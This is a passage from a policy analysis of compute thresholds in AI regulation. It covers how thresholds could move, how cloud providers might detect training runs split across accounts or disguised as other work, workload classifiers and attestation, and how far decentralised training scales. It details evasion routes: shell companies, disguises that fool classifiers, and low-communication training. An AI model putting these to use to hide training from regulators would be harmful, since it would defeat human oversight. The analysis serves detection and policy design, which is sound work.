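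Lowering the European threshold to match a threefold annual gain in training efficiency would take it from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. The first cut would put the threshold almost exactly at DeepSeek-V3's total training compute, where the 30% error the Commission accepts in compute estimates could determine whether the model was covered. A regulator who wanted to include that model would need a lower threshold. After about four years, the threshold would reach 10^23, the Commission's usual cutoff for general-purpose models, and nearly every such model would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

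Raising the threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to 4 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 × 10^27 after two. The developer of a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model would be freed from its duties after the first increase, even if nobody had shown the model to be safe. One remedy is to apply the higher threshold only to new models and to lift the duties on an older model only after an evaluation.

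A relative threshold makes that increase automatic. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That steady number suits a small regulator, but developers can't be sure in advance whether the rule will apply to them. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a model trained with 10^26 is covered. If a rival then trains a model with 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the smaller model is no longer covered. The regulator must also know the size of the largest run, which companies seldom publish. Publishing a fixed threshold once a year, calculated from confidential reports, would let developers plan, but the regulator would still depend on companies to disclose their runs to it.

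A threshold in effective compute would follow capability most directly if anyone could measure efficiency well. Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains is 2-fold to 50-fold a year, so a European threshold adjusted after two years could be anywhere from 4 × 10^21 to 2.5 × 10^24. An average rate would also be wrong for most developers, because their methods differ.

The measured efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger Transformers that activate only some of their parameters gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same series is always twice as efficient, so its annual gain is zero. A law that required adjusting the threshold for algorithmic efficiency without specifying a baseline would leave companies and regulators to argue over which one to use. Testing a developer's method on small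 models wouldn't settle the argument, because the largest gains may not appear at that scale.

Given these errors, a rule-maker would do better to treat efficiency estimates as a reason to review the threshold than to put them in a formula that sets it. Two thresholds would also serve the two aims better than one. A low, stable threshold could require only notification and basic documents, while a higher one that moves with the largest training runs could impose expensive duties. The EU already has a partial version of this, with thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25.

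### Who may change the number

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, as Kumar and Manning note. It does so through a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to block. The Commission could therefore respond fairly quickly to another model like DeepSeek-V3, or raise the threshold if it had too many models to supervise. But this flexibility also encourages lobbying, and the rules could change while a developer is halfway through a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A delegated act that lowers the threshold should state whether it applies to runs in progress and models already on the market.

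The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will be 16 times larger after two years, the longest gap allowed between reviews.

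The power to raise the threshold but not lower it fits poorly with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary must choose the threshold that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. If a new method made models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that dangerous, the criteria would require a lower threshold, but only Congress could lower it. It is also unclear whether an Under Secretary who had raised the threshold too far could correct the mistake, since repealing the increase would lower the threshold. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" would solve both problems, and Congress could limit the size of each reduction if it feared that the rule would spread to small developers.

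## Detecting a training run split across cloud accounts

Wherever lawmakers set the threshold, a developer that rents its chips can try to make one large training run look like several small ones. American banks have dealt with a similar trick for decades. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers break a large deposit into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Banks respond by adding up each customer's deposits and checking who really owns an account. Congress also made structuring a crime, even if the customer earned the money honestly.

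A cloud company can add up computing jobs much as a bank adds up ten $9,000 deposits to get $90,000. It has fewer large customers than a bank, but it is less sure what the total means, because ten jobs make up one training run only if they trained the same model.

### What cloud providers record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, draws on six interviews with cloud companies and a sample of their privacy policies to describe what providers know about their customers. For billing, a provider records which chips a customer rented and for how long, figures the customer can hardly falsify. It also measures power use and traffic between servers to keep its equipment working, and it meters data entering and leaving its clusters. Some providers record how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer could alter its jobs to distort these technical measurements,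 but this would probably slow them down.

Providers normally don't see a customer's code, data or model design, because they promise not to look. They have names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, but customers can fake much of this.

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a comment to the US government, Heim and Egan argued that standard billing lets providers monitor each customer's use. With the hardware formula, billing records alone give an upper limit on a customer's computation. If that limit is below the legal threshold, no job the customer ran with that provider can have exceeded the threshold. If the limit is higher, the customer may have trained one large model or many small ones, and the provider has to ask the customer or look more closely.

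Splitting a run among one provider's data centres achieves little, because that provider has the records for all of them. If a developer uses several providers, none of them has records of the whole run. *Governing Through the Cloud* argued that this was impractical because the next generation of models would need ten times as much computation as the last. With the threshold just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to keep each piece below it. That argument is weaker now, because it applies only to runs far above the threshold. A developer can split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP between just two providers and keep each piece below 10^26 FLOP.

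### How Seferis and Fist add up the pieces

The most detailed proposal for finding split runs comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. It builds on *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist co-wrote, and makes five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run training at the scale of the leading models.
- Those providers can record the measurements described above for every job.
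- They check who their customers are.
- They report large jobs and the customers behind them to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Slower training is still possible, but Seferis and Fist count a run as "effectively safe" if the developer needs three years or more to finish it. By then the leading models will have advanced and regulators will have had time to react.

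The method is meant to catch three kinds of structuring. In sequential splitting, one job partly trains the model, and another, perhaps under a different account, continues from the resulting parameters. In parallel splitting, several jobs train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates. Masking means disguising a training job as something else, such as a chatbot service or a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist consider sequential splitting the easiest, because switching accounts leaves the technical work almost the same.

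The provider starts by sorting each job into one of three classes. A job counts as "training" if the customer declares it as such or if it exceeds all three limits on total operations, speed and internal data traffic. If it exceeds one or two, it is "potentially training". If it exceeds none, it is "non-training".

The provider or regulator then examines every period in which each customer was active. It adds up the jobs that ran one after another, the parallel jobs that exchanged a lot of data, and combinations of both. If the combined operations or the combined speed exceed a limit, an inspector examines the customer more closely.

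| Limit | What it measures | Setting for a threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| C | Total operations | 10^24 for a single job, 10^26 for linked jobs together |
| R | Operations per second | So low that 10^26 operations take at least three to four years |
| B | Data per second between the servers in one job | About the speed of the best connections between chips |
| D | Total data exchanged between separate jobs | Model size × number of updates, reduced by a few factors of ten |

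The limit on total operations is much lower for a single job because a hundred jobs of 10^24 operations could add up to a run of 10^26. At the prices assumed earlier, renting chips for 10^24 operations costs about $1.8 million.

Masking a training run is hard at this stage because exceeding any one limit makes a job "potentially training". Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can only add activity to a job and can't remove the operations that training needs. That is true of total operations, but a customer can reduce speed or internal traffic by training less efficiently. The test also flags many legitimate jobs. Nearly any job on a modern AI cluster uses the fastest connections available, so even a job on two servers could exceed B. The first step therefore rules out few AI jobs, and the later steps must do most of the sorting.

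### The speed limit and the customers it would flag

Of the four limits, R matters most. Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so a run that takes at least three years to complete 10^26 operations averages at most about 10^18 operations per second. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the limit corresponds to about 2,700 H100s, or about 270 for the European threshold of 10^25.

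A customer that stays below this speed, R, needs at least three years to reach the legal threshold, however it divides the work into consecutive jobs. If it trains faster, each job exceeds R by itself, even when every job runs under a different name. The inspector would still have to find out that the jobs belonged together, since each customer could truthfully say that its own job was below the legal threshold.

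The same limit would flag many customers who aren't training anything large. For every million H100s that cloud companies rent out, at most 370 customers can be using 2,700 or more at once, and at most 3,700 can be using 270 or more. The real numbers would be lower because the biggest customers rent far more than the minimum. Renting 2,700 H100s for a year costs about $59 million, and a provider probably knows every such customer personally. Renting 270 costs about $6 million, which many start-ups, research institutes and ordinary companies that run AI services can afford. A regulator could plausibly question everyone above the American limit, but it would need a less laborious way to sort the customers above the European one.

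The numbers also depend on details that Seferis and Fist leave unspecified. If providers used the chips' peak speed instead of assuming 40% utilisation, a customer would reach the American limit with about 1,100 H100s. Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them would reach the limit, and a fixed limit would flag more customers every year.

As written, the method also flags short bursts. A customer who rents 3,000 H100s for one hour spends about $7,500 and exceeds R, but performs less than a twenty-thousandth of 10^26 operations. Averaging the speed over 30 days would remove most such cases, because a customer would then have to spend about $4.8 million in a month to reach the American limit, or $480,000 to reach the European one.

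Seferis and Fist call their analysis a demonstration, but they argue from the five assumptions and didn't test the method on real jobs. A cloud company could test it at modest cost by running it on last year's billing and traffic records. That would show how many customers the method flags, and adding a few simulated split runs to the records would show how many of those runs it finds. The usage data that Google and others have published isn't suitable for this test because, as Seferis and Fist note, it doesn't represent training at the scale of the leading models.

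### One developer under several names

The method starts from a customer, so it works only if somebody knows which accounts belong to the same customer. Suppose a developer splits a run of 10^26 operations among twelve companies with no visible connection. Each rents just under 2,700 H100s, and by training in parallel they finish in about three months. Each company spends about $15 million, and none exceeds the speed limit. For a run of 10^25 operations, each would spend about $1.5 million.

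Each of these companies would perform more than 8 × 10^24 operations, so its work would count as "potentially training", and a central body that received all the reports would have twelve. But nothing in the reports would connect the companies except the data they exchanged. Seferis and Fist's algorithm looks for such exchanges only among one customer's jobs. A regulator should search for them across all customers, which would require the providers to compare their traffic records.

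Otherwise, detection depends on identity checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed borrowing these from banking, where know-your-customer rules require a bank to establish who its clients are. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends the stricter checks that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owner. These are affordable for a few hundred customers who each spend millions of dollars, but would be excessive for everyone who rents a server. The checks also have to keep up with forgery, since websites already offer AI-generated photographs of fake identity documents.

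Ordinary checks can miss even a well-known institution. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, the case became known only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

The number of providers matters too. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even across several locations. That is slightly more than Seferis and Fist assume, though they say the exact figure isn't important. But a provider can host a piece of a run without being able to host the whole run. In the example, each piece needs at most 2,700 H100s, or 270 under the European threshold, which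 a company could supply with 34 ordinary eight-chip servers. The reporting duty should therefore apply to any company that can rent out enough chips for a meaningful piece of a run, which would include many more than ten companies.

Shared reporting would also have to cross borders. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. If one country's providers don't report, a developer can run part of the training there. A developer that owns its data centres has no independent provider to report on it.

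Customers also have reason to object to shared reporting. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that exchanging details of training runs could reveal trade secrets and raise competition concerns. A Harvard law journal article, *Compute Monitoring*, points out that governments could make providers disclose more than usage data, even though providers promise their customers confidentiality. Seferis and Fist suggest reporting code numbers instead of names. This protects customers from each other, but every provider must use the same code for the same customer, so someone has to hold the key that links codes to customers.

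### Know-your-customer and remote-access rules in 2026

The United States has considered general identity checks for cloud customers for several years without adopting the kind of system Seferis and Fist assume. *Does the IaaS order represent the emergence of anti cloud laundering law*, by the law firm Freshfields, compared an early version to anti-money-laundering law. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those who train very large models. Critics said checking every foreign customer would do little against hackers, invade privacy and make American companies less competitive. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the proposed reports on training. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have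 proposed know-your-customer rules, but still treats the lack of oversight as a gap to close.

Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, has considered applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. One condition is that the buyer uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Bureau of Industry and Security, Federal Register, 2026).

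A broader rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, BIS held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore legally use one in another country. BIS says in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the new rule is meant to close that route.

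The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Data centres that already serve such customers at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

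Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Like Seferis and Fist's R, the limit restricts speed, and it falls between their American and European figures.

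| Limit | H100s | Rental per year | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R for the European threshold | 270 | $6 million | 3 years | 30 years |
| US remote-access rule | 760 | $17 million | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| R for the American threshold | 2,700 | $59 million | 4 months | 3 years |

The remote-access rule also adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, meaning sites whose operators network them to share work and data as a unified whole, so splitting a job among one company's linked sites doesn't avoid the limit. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, though, a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of two unconnected companies might not exceed the limit at either. The firm lists how the rule adds up computing power as a key issue for comments.

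This rule can help a regulator enforce a compute threshold because it gives providers a reason to find out who owns their customers. But it depends on where a customer is headquartered, not on what the customer trains. It doesn't cover an American developer that splits a run among American providers, and no federal rule requires those providers to report the run.

State and European laws don't require cloud providers to report large training runs. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. SB 53, which California adopted instead, has no such requirement. The EU's AI Act places its duties on those who develop or supply models, so a cloud company doesn't have to notify the European Commission when a customer crosses 10^25 FLOP. Either legislature could require providers to file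 short reports based on the invoices they already prepare.

### Jobs that exchange almost no data

If identity checks fail to link the accounts, the remaining evidence is the traffic between their jobs. In ordinary training, copies of a model exchange updates about as large as the model after every step. At two bytes per parameter, one update for Llama 3.1 405B is 810 gigabytes. Training on 15.6 trillion tokens at 16 million tokens per step would take almost a million steps, and each copy would send about 800,000 terabytes in total.

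Seferis and Fist would set the limit on data exchange, D, a few orders of magnitude below the usual amount, which here is 800,000 terabytes. Dividing by 1,000 gives a limit of 800 terabytes. In the low-communication experiments they cite, separate sites exchanged about 500 times less data than usual. That would be 1,600 terabytes here, still above the limit, but a developer that reduced the exchange 2,000-fold would be below it. Lowering D further would flag more innocent customers, because 800 terabytes over three months is only about 0.8 gigabits per second, and companies that copy large databases between clouds can easily reach that.

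Seferis and Fist give further reasons for confidence. A training job normally has little need to exchange data with the outside world, so any large exchange is suspicious, and updates at regular intervals make a recognisable pattern. The experiments also used only four sites with eight chips each, to train models of up to a billion parameters. This small scale is becoming less reassuring, since Transformer mentions a 10-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryć, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also warns that these methods increase the risk of compute structuring.

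Seferis and Fist expect their method to fail in only one case, when the training jobs exchange almost no data. Their example is a model made of several "experts", each of which handles some of the input. If a developer can train the experts separately and then combine them with a little fine-tuning, the jobs exchange nothing until the end. Researchers have done this with small models. Reinforcement learning may create a similar problem because, as Transformer notes, it needs fewer updates between chips than pre-training.

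Part of this weakness is easy to remove. When the jobs belong to one known customer, a regulator can total the customer's chips and ask what they were used for, without first seeing the jobs exchange data. This flags more companies with many unrelated projects, but a run whose jobs exchange almost no data then goes undetected only if the developer also hides behind several names.

### Telling training from other work

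Once the method has flagged a customer, someone has to find out whether that customer was training a model. The simplest check is to ask the customer and compare the answer with the provider's measurements. If a company says its 3,000 chips are used to answer questions from the public, the provider should see matching internet traffic. Workload classification automates this comparison by using technical measurements to infer whether a job is AI training.

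*Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers that were 95% accurate on records from a university's computing centre. It suggests that they would be less accurate in a commercial cloud, where hardware and software vary more, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the kind of classifier that Seferis and Fist's approach needs. Their 1,404 test runs on nine Nvidia chip models included training, ordinary use of AI models, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. They took nine measurements once a second that the chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, missing 1.1% of training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of other work.

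That false-alarm rate is a problem when hidden training is rare. Suppose 1,000 large customers say they aren't training and one of them is lying. The classifier would probably flag the liar, along with about 31 honest customers. Rahman and Tajdari's figures are for 30-second samples, so a provider can reduce random errors by watching a job for days, but longer observation won't help if an honest customer's work consistently resembles training.

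They also tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with other work or slowing the chips down, and retrained the classifier after each round. To simulate an unfamiliar disguise, they tested the classifier on each family without training it on any examples from that family. It recognised 95% of the disguised work on average. When the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detection fell to between 43% and 87%.

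The classifier did best on training spread over several chips, detecting it at least 99.6% of the time, because traffic between chips gives extra clues. This is encouraging for large runs, but the biggest test used eight chips, and a run near the American threshold uses tens of thousands.

Disguising a training run also costs money. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded its current in five-second samples. Their classifier separated training, ordinary use of AI models and other computing with 97% accuracy. They then tried four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. If a large run slowed by the same amount, renting chips for 10^26 operations would cost between $250 million and $590 million instead of about $180 million. A company wouldn't pay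 that much just to avoid paperwork, though a developer might pay it to evade a ban.

When a classifier was tested on each of the four disguises after seeing only the other three, it caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed ordinary use with a kind of fine-tuning that changes few of the model's parameters, and the classifier caught it in 48% to 88% of samples. Adding a rule that checks for a brief dip in power when the parameters change raised this to at least 98%. Because this disguise leaves most parameters unchanged, it suits small modifications better than training a large model from scratch.

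A newer study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), includes a detector that checks whether the current matches the work the operator declared. The detector is built without examples of training or of disguises, so an inspector wouldn't have to anticipate each new disguise. It does require a specific declaration from the operator, which suits the flagged customers in Seferis and Fist's scheme.

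Even an accurate classifier can undercount the legal total when a developer uses reinforcement learning. In the earlier example of a model that generates a trillion tokens and trains on a tenth of them, generating text takes 77% of the computation. A classifier would probably label that work as ordinary use, although the law may count it toward the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, predicts that training and use will become harder to tell apart as they converge. A provider should therefore treat text generation by a customer who also trains models as possible training computation, and ask the customer how the text was used.

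### Proof of what the chips ran

A classifier estimates what a chip was doing, while attestation would give an inspector checkable records that the customer can't alter afterwards. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme that starts with the chips instead of the customers. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The developer would keep a training transcript, which records the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would take a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that explains each fingerprint. The inspector could then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the transcript is true.

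Unlike adding up compute across accounts, this wouldn't require the inspector to know who is behind an account, because chips can be selected without that information. If 2,700 chips out of a million were used in a hidden run, a random sample of about 1,100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A transcript that starts from partly trained parameters also leads back to the job that produced them, so an inspector could follow a sequential run from one account to the next. Experts trained separately would be harder to connect, since each could have its own complete and accurate transcript.

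Shavit's scheme needs new software inside the chips and a register of who owns them, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. The transcripts also contain valuable secrets. A 2023 follow-up by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud showed how a developer could prove which data it had trained on, but *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that the method requires sharing sensitive data with the inspector.

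Confidential computing might solve the secrecy problem. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that keeps code and data secret even from the cloud company and can issue a signed statement about what ran there. A customer could use such a statement to prove how much computation a job took without revealing anything else. Cloud companies already sell confidential computing as a security product, but *Governing Through the Cloud* found in 2024 that using it to audit training was largely unexplored. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building the necessary functions into chips and servers would take two to four years.

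Protected measurements are closer to use than full transcripts. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would need three protections against an operator who controls the machine, all of which they leave to future work: readings that the operator can't falsify, signatures that prevent it from replaying old readings, and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. An ordinary cloud customer is easier to monitor, because the provider controls the machine's basic software and can take the readings itself. The protections become necessary when a customer rents whole machines and runs all the software on them, or when the provider is helping the developer. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor doesn't rely on the operator's software, but somebody has to install and guard it, and they have tested it on only one chip.

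## Estimating how far training across many small sites can scale

A developer that owns its chips can spread them over many small sites, each below any cluster threshold, and no cloud provider will have records of their use. A legal threshold on training operations still applies, and training this way usually takes more operations, but the run is harder to detect. How much this matters depends on how good a model the developer can train across such sites and what it would cost.

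### Why chips usually sit close together

A leading model is too large for one chip, so developers split each copy across a group of chips, which pass intermediate results to one another. Developers run many such groups in parallel, each training on its own share of the data. After every step, the groups average their adjustments to the model and all apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical.

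These exchanges need very fast connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give usual speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server and tens between servers. A typical home connection uploads less than a hundredth of a gigabyte per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over such connections would take about 5,000 years, because training needs about 235,000 updates and exchanging each one for the model's 671 billion parameters would take about eight days.

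Distance also causes delays, because signals in optical fibre travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, as the researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer. And because all the chips work in step, one broken chip can stop the rest. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data will limit training even in the largest single data centres at around 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

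### Local steps and averaged updates

Low-communication training lets the copies drift apart for a while before bringing them back together. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
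3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved, and the sites average these changes.
4. The sites use the average to update the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

In its simplest form, the last step is:

new shared parameters = old shared parameters + rate × average change

With a rate of 1, this is plain averaging. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes the model much better. If the sites take 100 steps between exchanges, they send a hundredth as much data as they would by exchanging after every step. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

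Compression reduces the data further. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 64 × 14, or 896 bits. Sending every change at the full 32 bits would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each site kept a record of what it hadn't sent and added it to later updates, so it eventually sent small changes that persisted.

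Other versions reduce the time sites spend waiting. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also lets the sites run at different speeds. A central program collects each fragment from whichever sites are ready, combines the copies with more weight on sites that have processed more data, and sends back the result. If a site fails, the others keep training.

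Douillard and colleagues found that results are worse if this program doesn't wait for slower sites. In a test with two generations of Google's chips, requiring only one site to be ready reduced the average score on text tests from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding a short grace period raised it to 55.3 without leaving any chips idle.

An enforcer could also look for the central program, but some newer methods do without one. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) had sites exchange updates with a few randomly chosen partners and got results competitive with DiLoCo's. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* takes a similar approach and does most of the mixing between sites while the chips keep working. It was tested on models of up to about a billion parameters.

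All these methods need every site to hold a whole copy of the model. Avraham and colleagues' system, Agora, instead splits the model into seven consecutive stages and gives each participant one, so participants can use ordinary gaming graphics cards. They must constantly pass intermediate results over the internet, which Agora compresses about a hundredfold. The approach suits larger models better, because as a model grows, the computation in each layer increases faster than the data that leaves it.

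### One company's data centres and strangers' chips

Kryś and colleagues separate two uses of these methods that policy debates often confuse. They use "distributed training" for a run that one organisation coordinates across several distant data centres, and "decentralised training" for a run in which a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge.

Large companies split training runs across sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, and they cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. OpenAI and Google have already trained models such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could link about a dozen sites for a single 10-gigawatt run, but predicts that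 companies will first build individual sites of several gigawatts. Splitting a run this way would not help a developer hide it, since each site would still be among the largest industrial consumers of power in its region.

Decentralised projects use much smaller sites, but they recruit participants in public and often publish their progress. It can be unclear who the developer is, since no single participant in a volunteer run of 10^26 FLOP would reach SB 53's threshold alone. For now, there is usually an organisation to hold responsible. Pluralis Research, for example, built Agora, chose the model and the data, and ran the service that admitted participants. Both the American and the European rules would be harder to apply to a run with no such organisation, but Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training system in 2025. A legislature could settle most cases by counting all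 the contributors' computation towards whoever organises the run.

Regulators worry most about a single organisation that can plan and pay for a training run but spreads it across small sites with ordinary internet connections. Nobody has published an example of such a run, so the evidence has to come from volunteer projects and companies' experiments, which each share some of its features.

### The largest runs so far

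The table lists the main published runs, with one ordinary run for comparison. Most of the compute figures are calculated at six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Who took part | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Approved participants, up to 14 sites | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Lidin and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Lidin and colleagues |
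| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | Anyone, at most 20 at a time | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Lidin and colleagues |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test, April 2026 | Google only | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | Douillard and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | Anyone, 330 machines in total | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Avraham and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Meta only, ordinary training | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's figures |

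Of these training runs over the internet, Covenant-72B used the most computation, about a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one. Llama 3.1 405B, which was no longer among the largest models by 2026, used 79 times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had used about a thousand times as much as the biggest runs over the internet.

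Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second joined the regions, a speed that existing connections between data centres can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over the same kind of link. Google hasn't said how much data the run used, so the run's compute is unknown.

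The best evidence on whether models trained this way are as good as ordinary ones comes from Google's controlled tests. The 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8% on text tests when trained on eight separate groups of chips and 70.1% when trained in the ordinary way. Tests at up to 9 billion parameters gave similar results. Douillard and colleagues also simulated the breakdowns expected with 1.2 million chips. The chips did useful work 88% of the time with Decoupled DiLoCo and 58% with the best ordinary method, without lowering test scores.

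Covenant-72B is harder to judge. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had almost twice as much training data. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training data has improved since then, which could easily hide a loss from distributed training. Lidin and colleagues themselves say the comparison isn't fully controlled. Earlier models were clearly poor. Consilience 40B scored 24.2% on the same test, about what a model would get by guessing among four answers.

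Lidin and colleagues report that participants spent 94.5% of their time computing, with each round consisting of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. They also report that each participant could download at no more than 500 megabits per second, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Each participant had to download up to 19 compressed updates per round, each about 2 gigabytes, which would take up to ten minutes at that speed. The limit may have applied to each of a participant's eight chips, in which case the sites had connections of several gigabits per second, comparable to Google's and much faster than a household's.

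Avraham and colleagues found that training Pluralis-8B on gaming cards and home internet connections was 63% as efficient as using an ordinary H100 cluster, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. The model's prediction errors stayed close to those of a reference run at a single site.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training because most of the work is generating attempts, which a slightly outdated copy of the model can do. To make INTELLECT-2, the start-up Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines to give a 32-billion-parameter model further training in reasoning. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that updated the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the reason may be unrelated to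 the distance between machines.

### Forecasts of growth

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while the largest ordinary runs grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will keep growing 20-fold a year for that long.

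To find an upper limit, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a network could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the European threshold. The computers that maintain Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre capable of about 3 × 10^27 operations. Folding@home relied on goodwill, whereas people run Bitcoin computers for a chance of profit, so a training network might grow much larger if it could pay its participants well.

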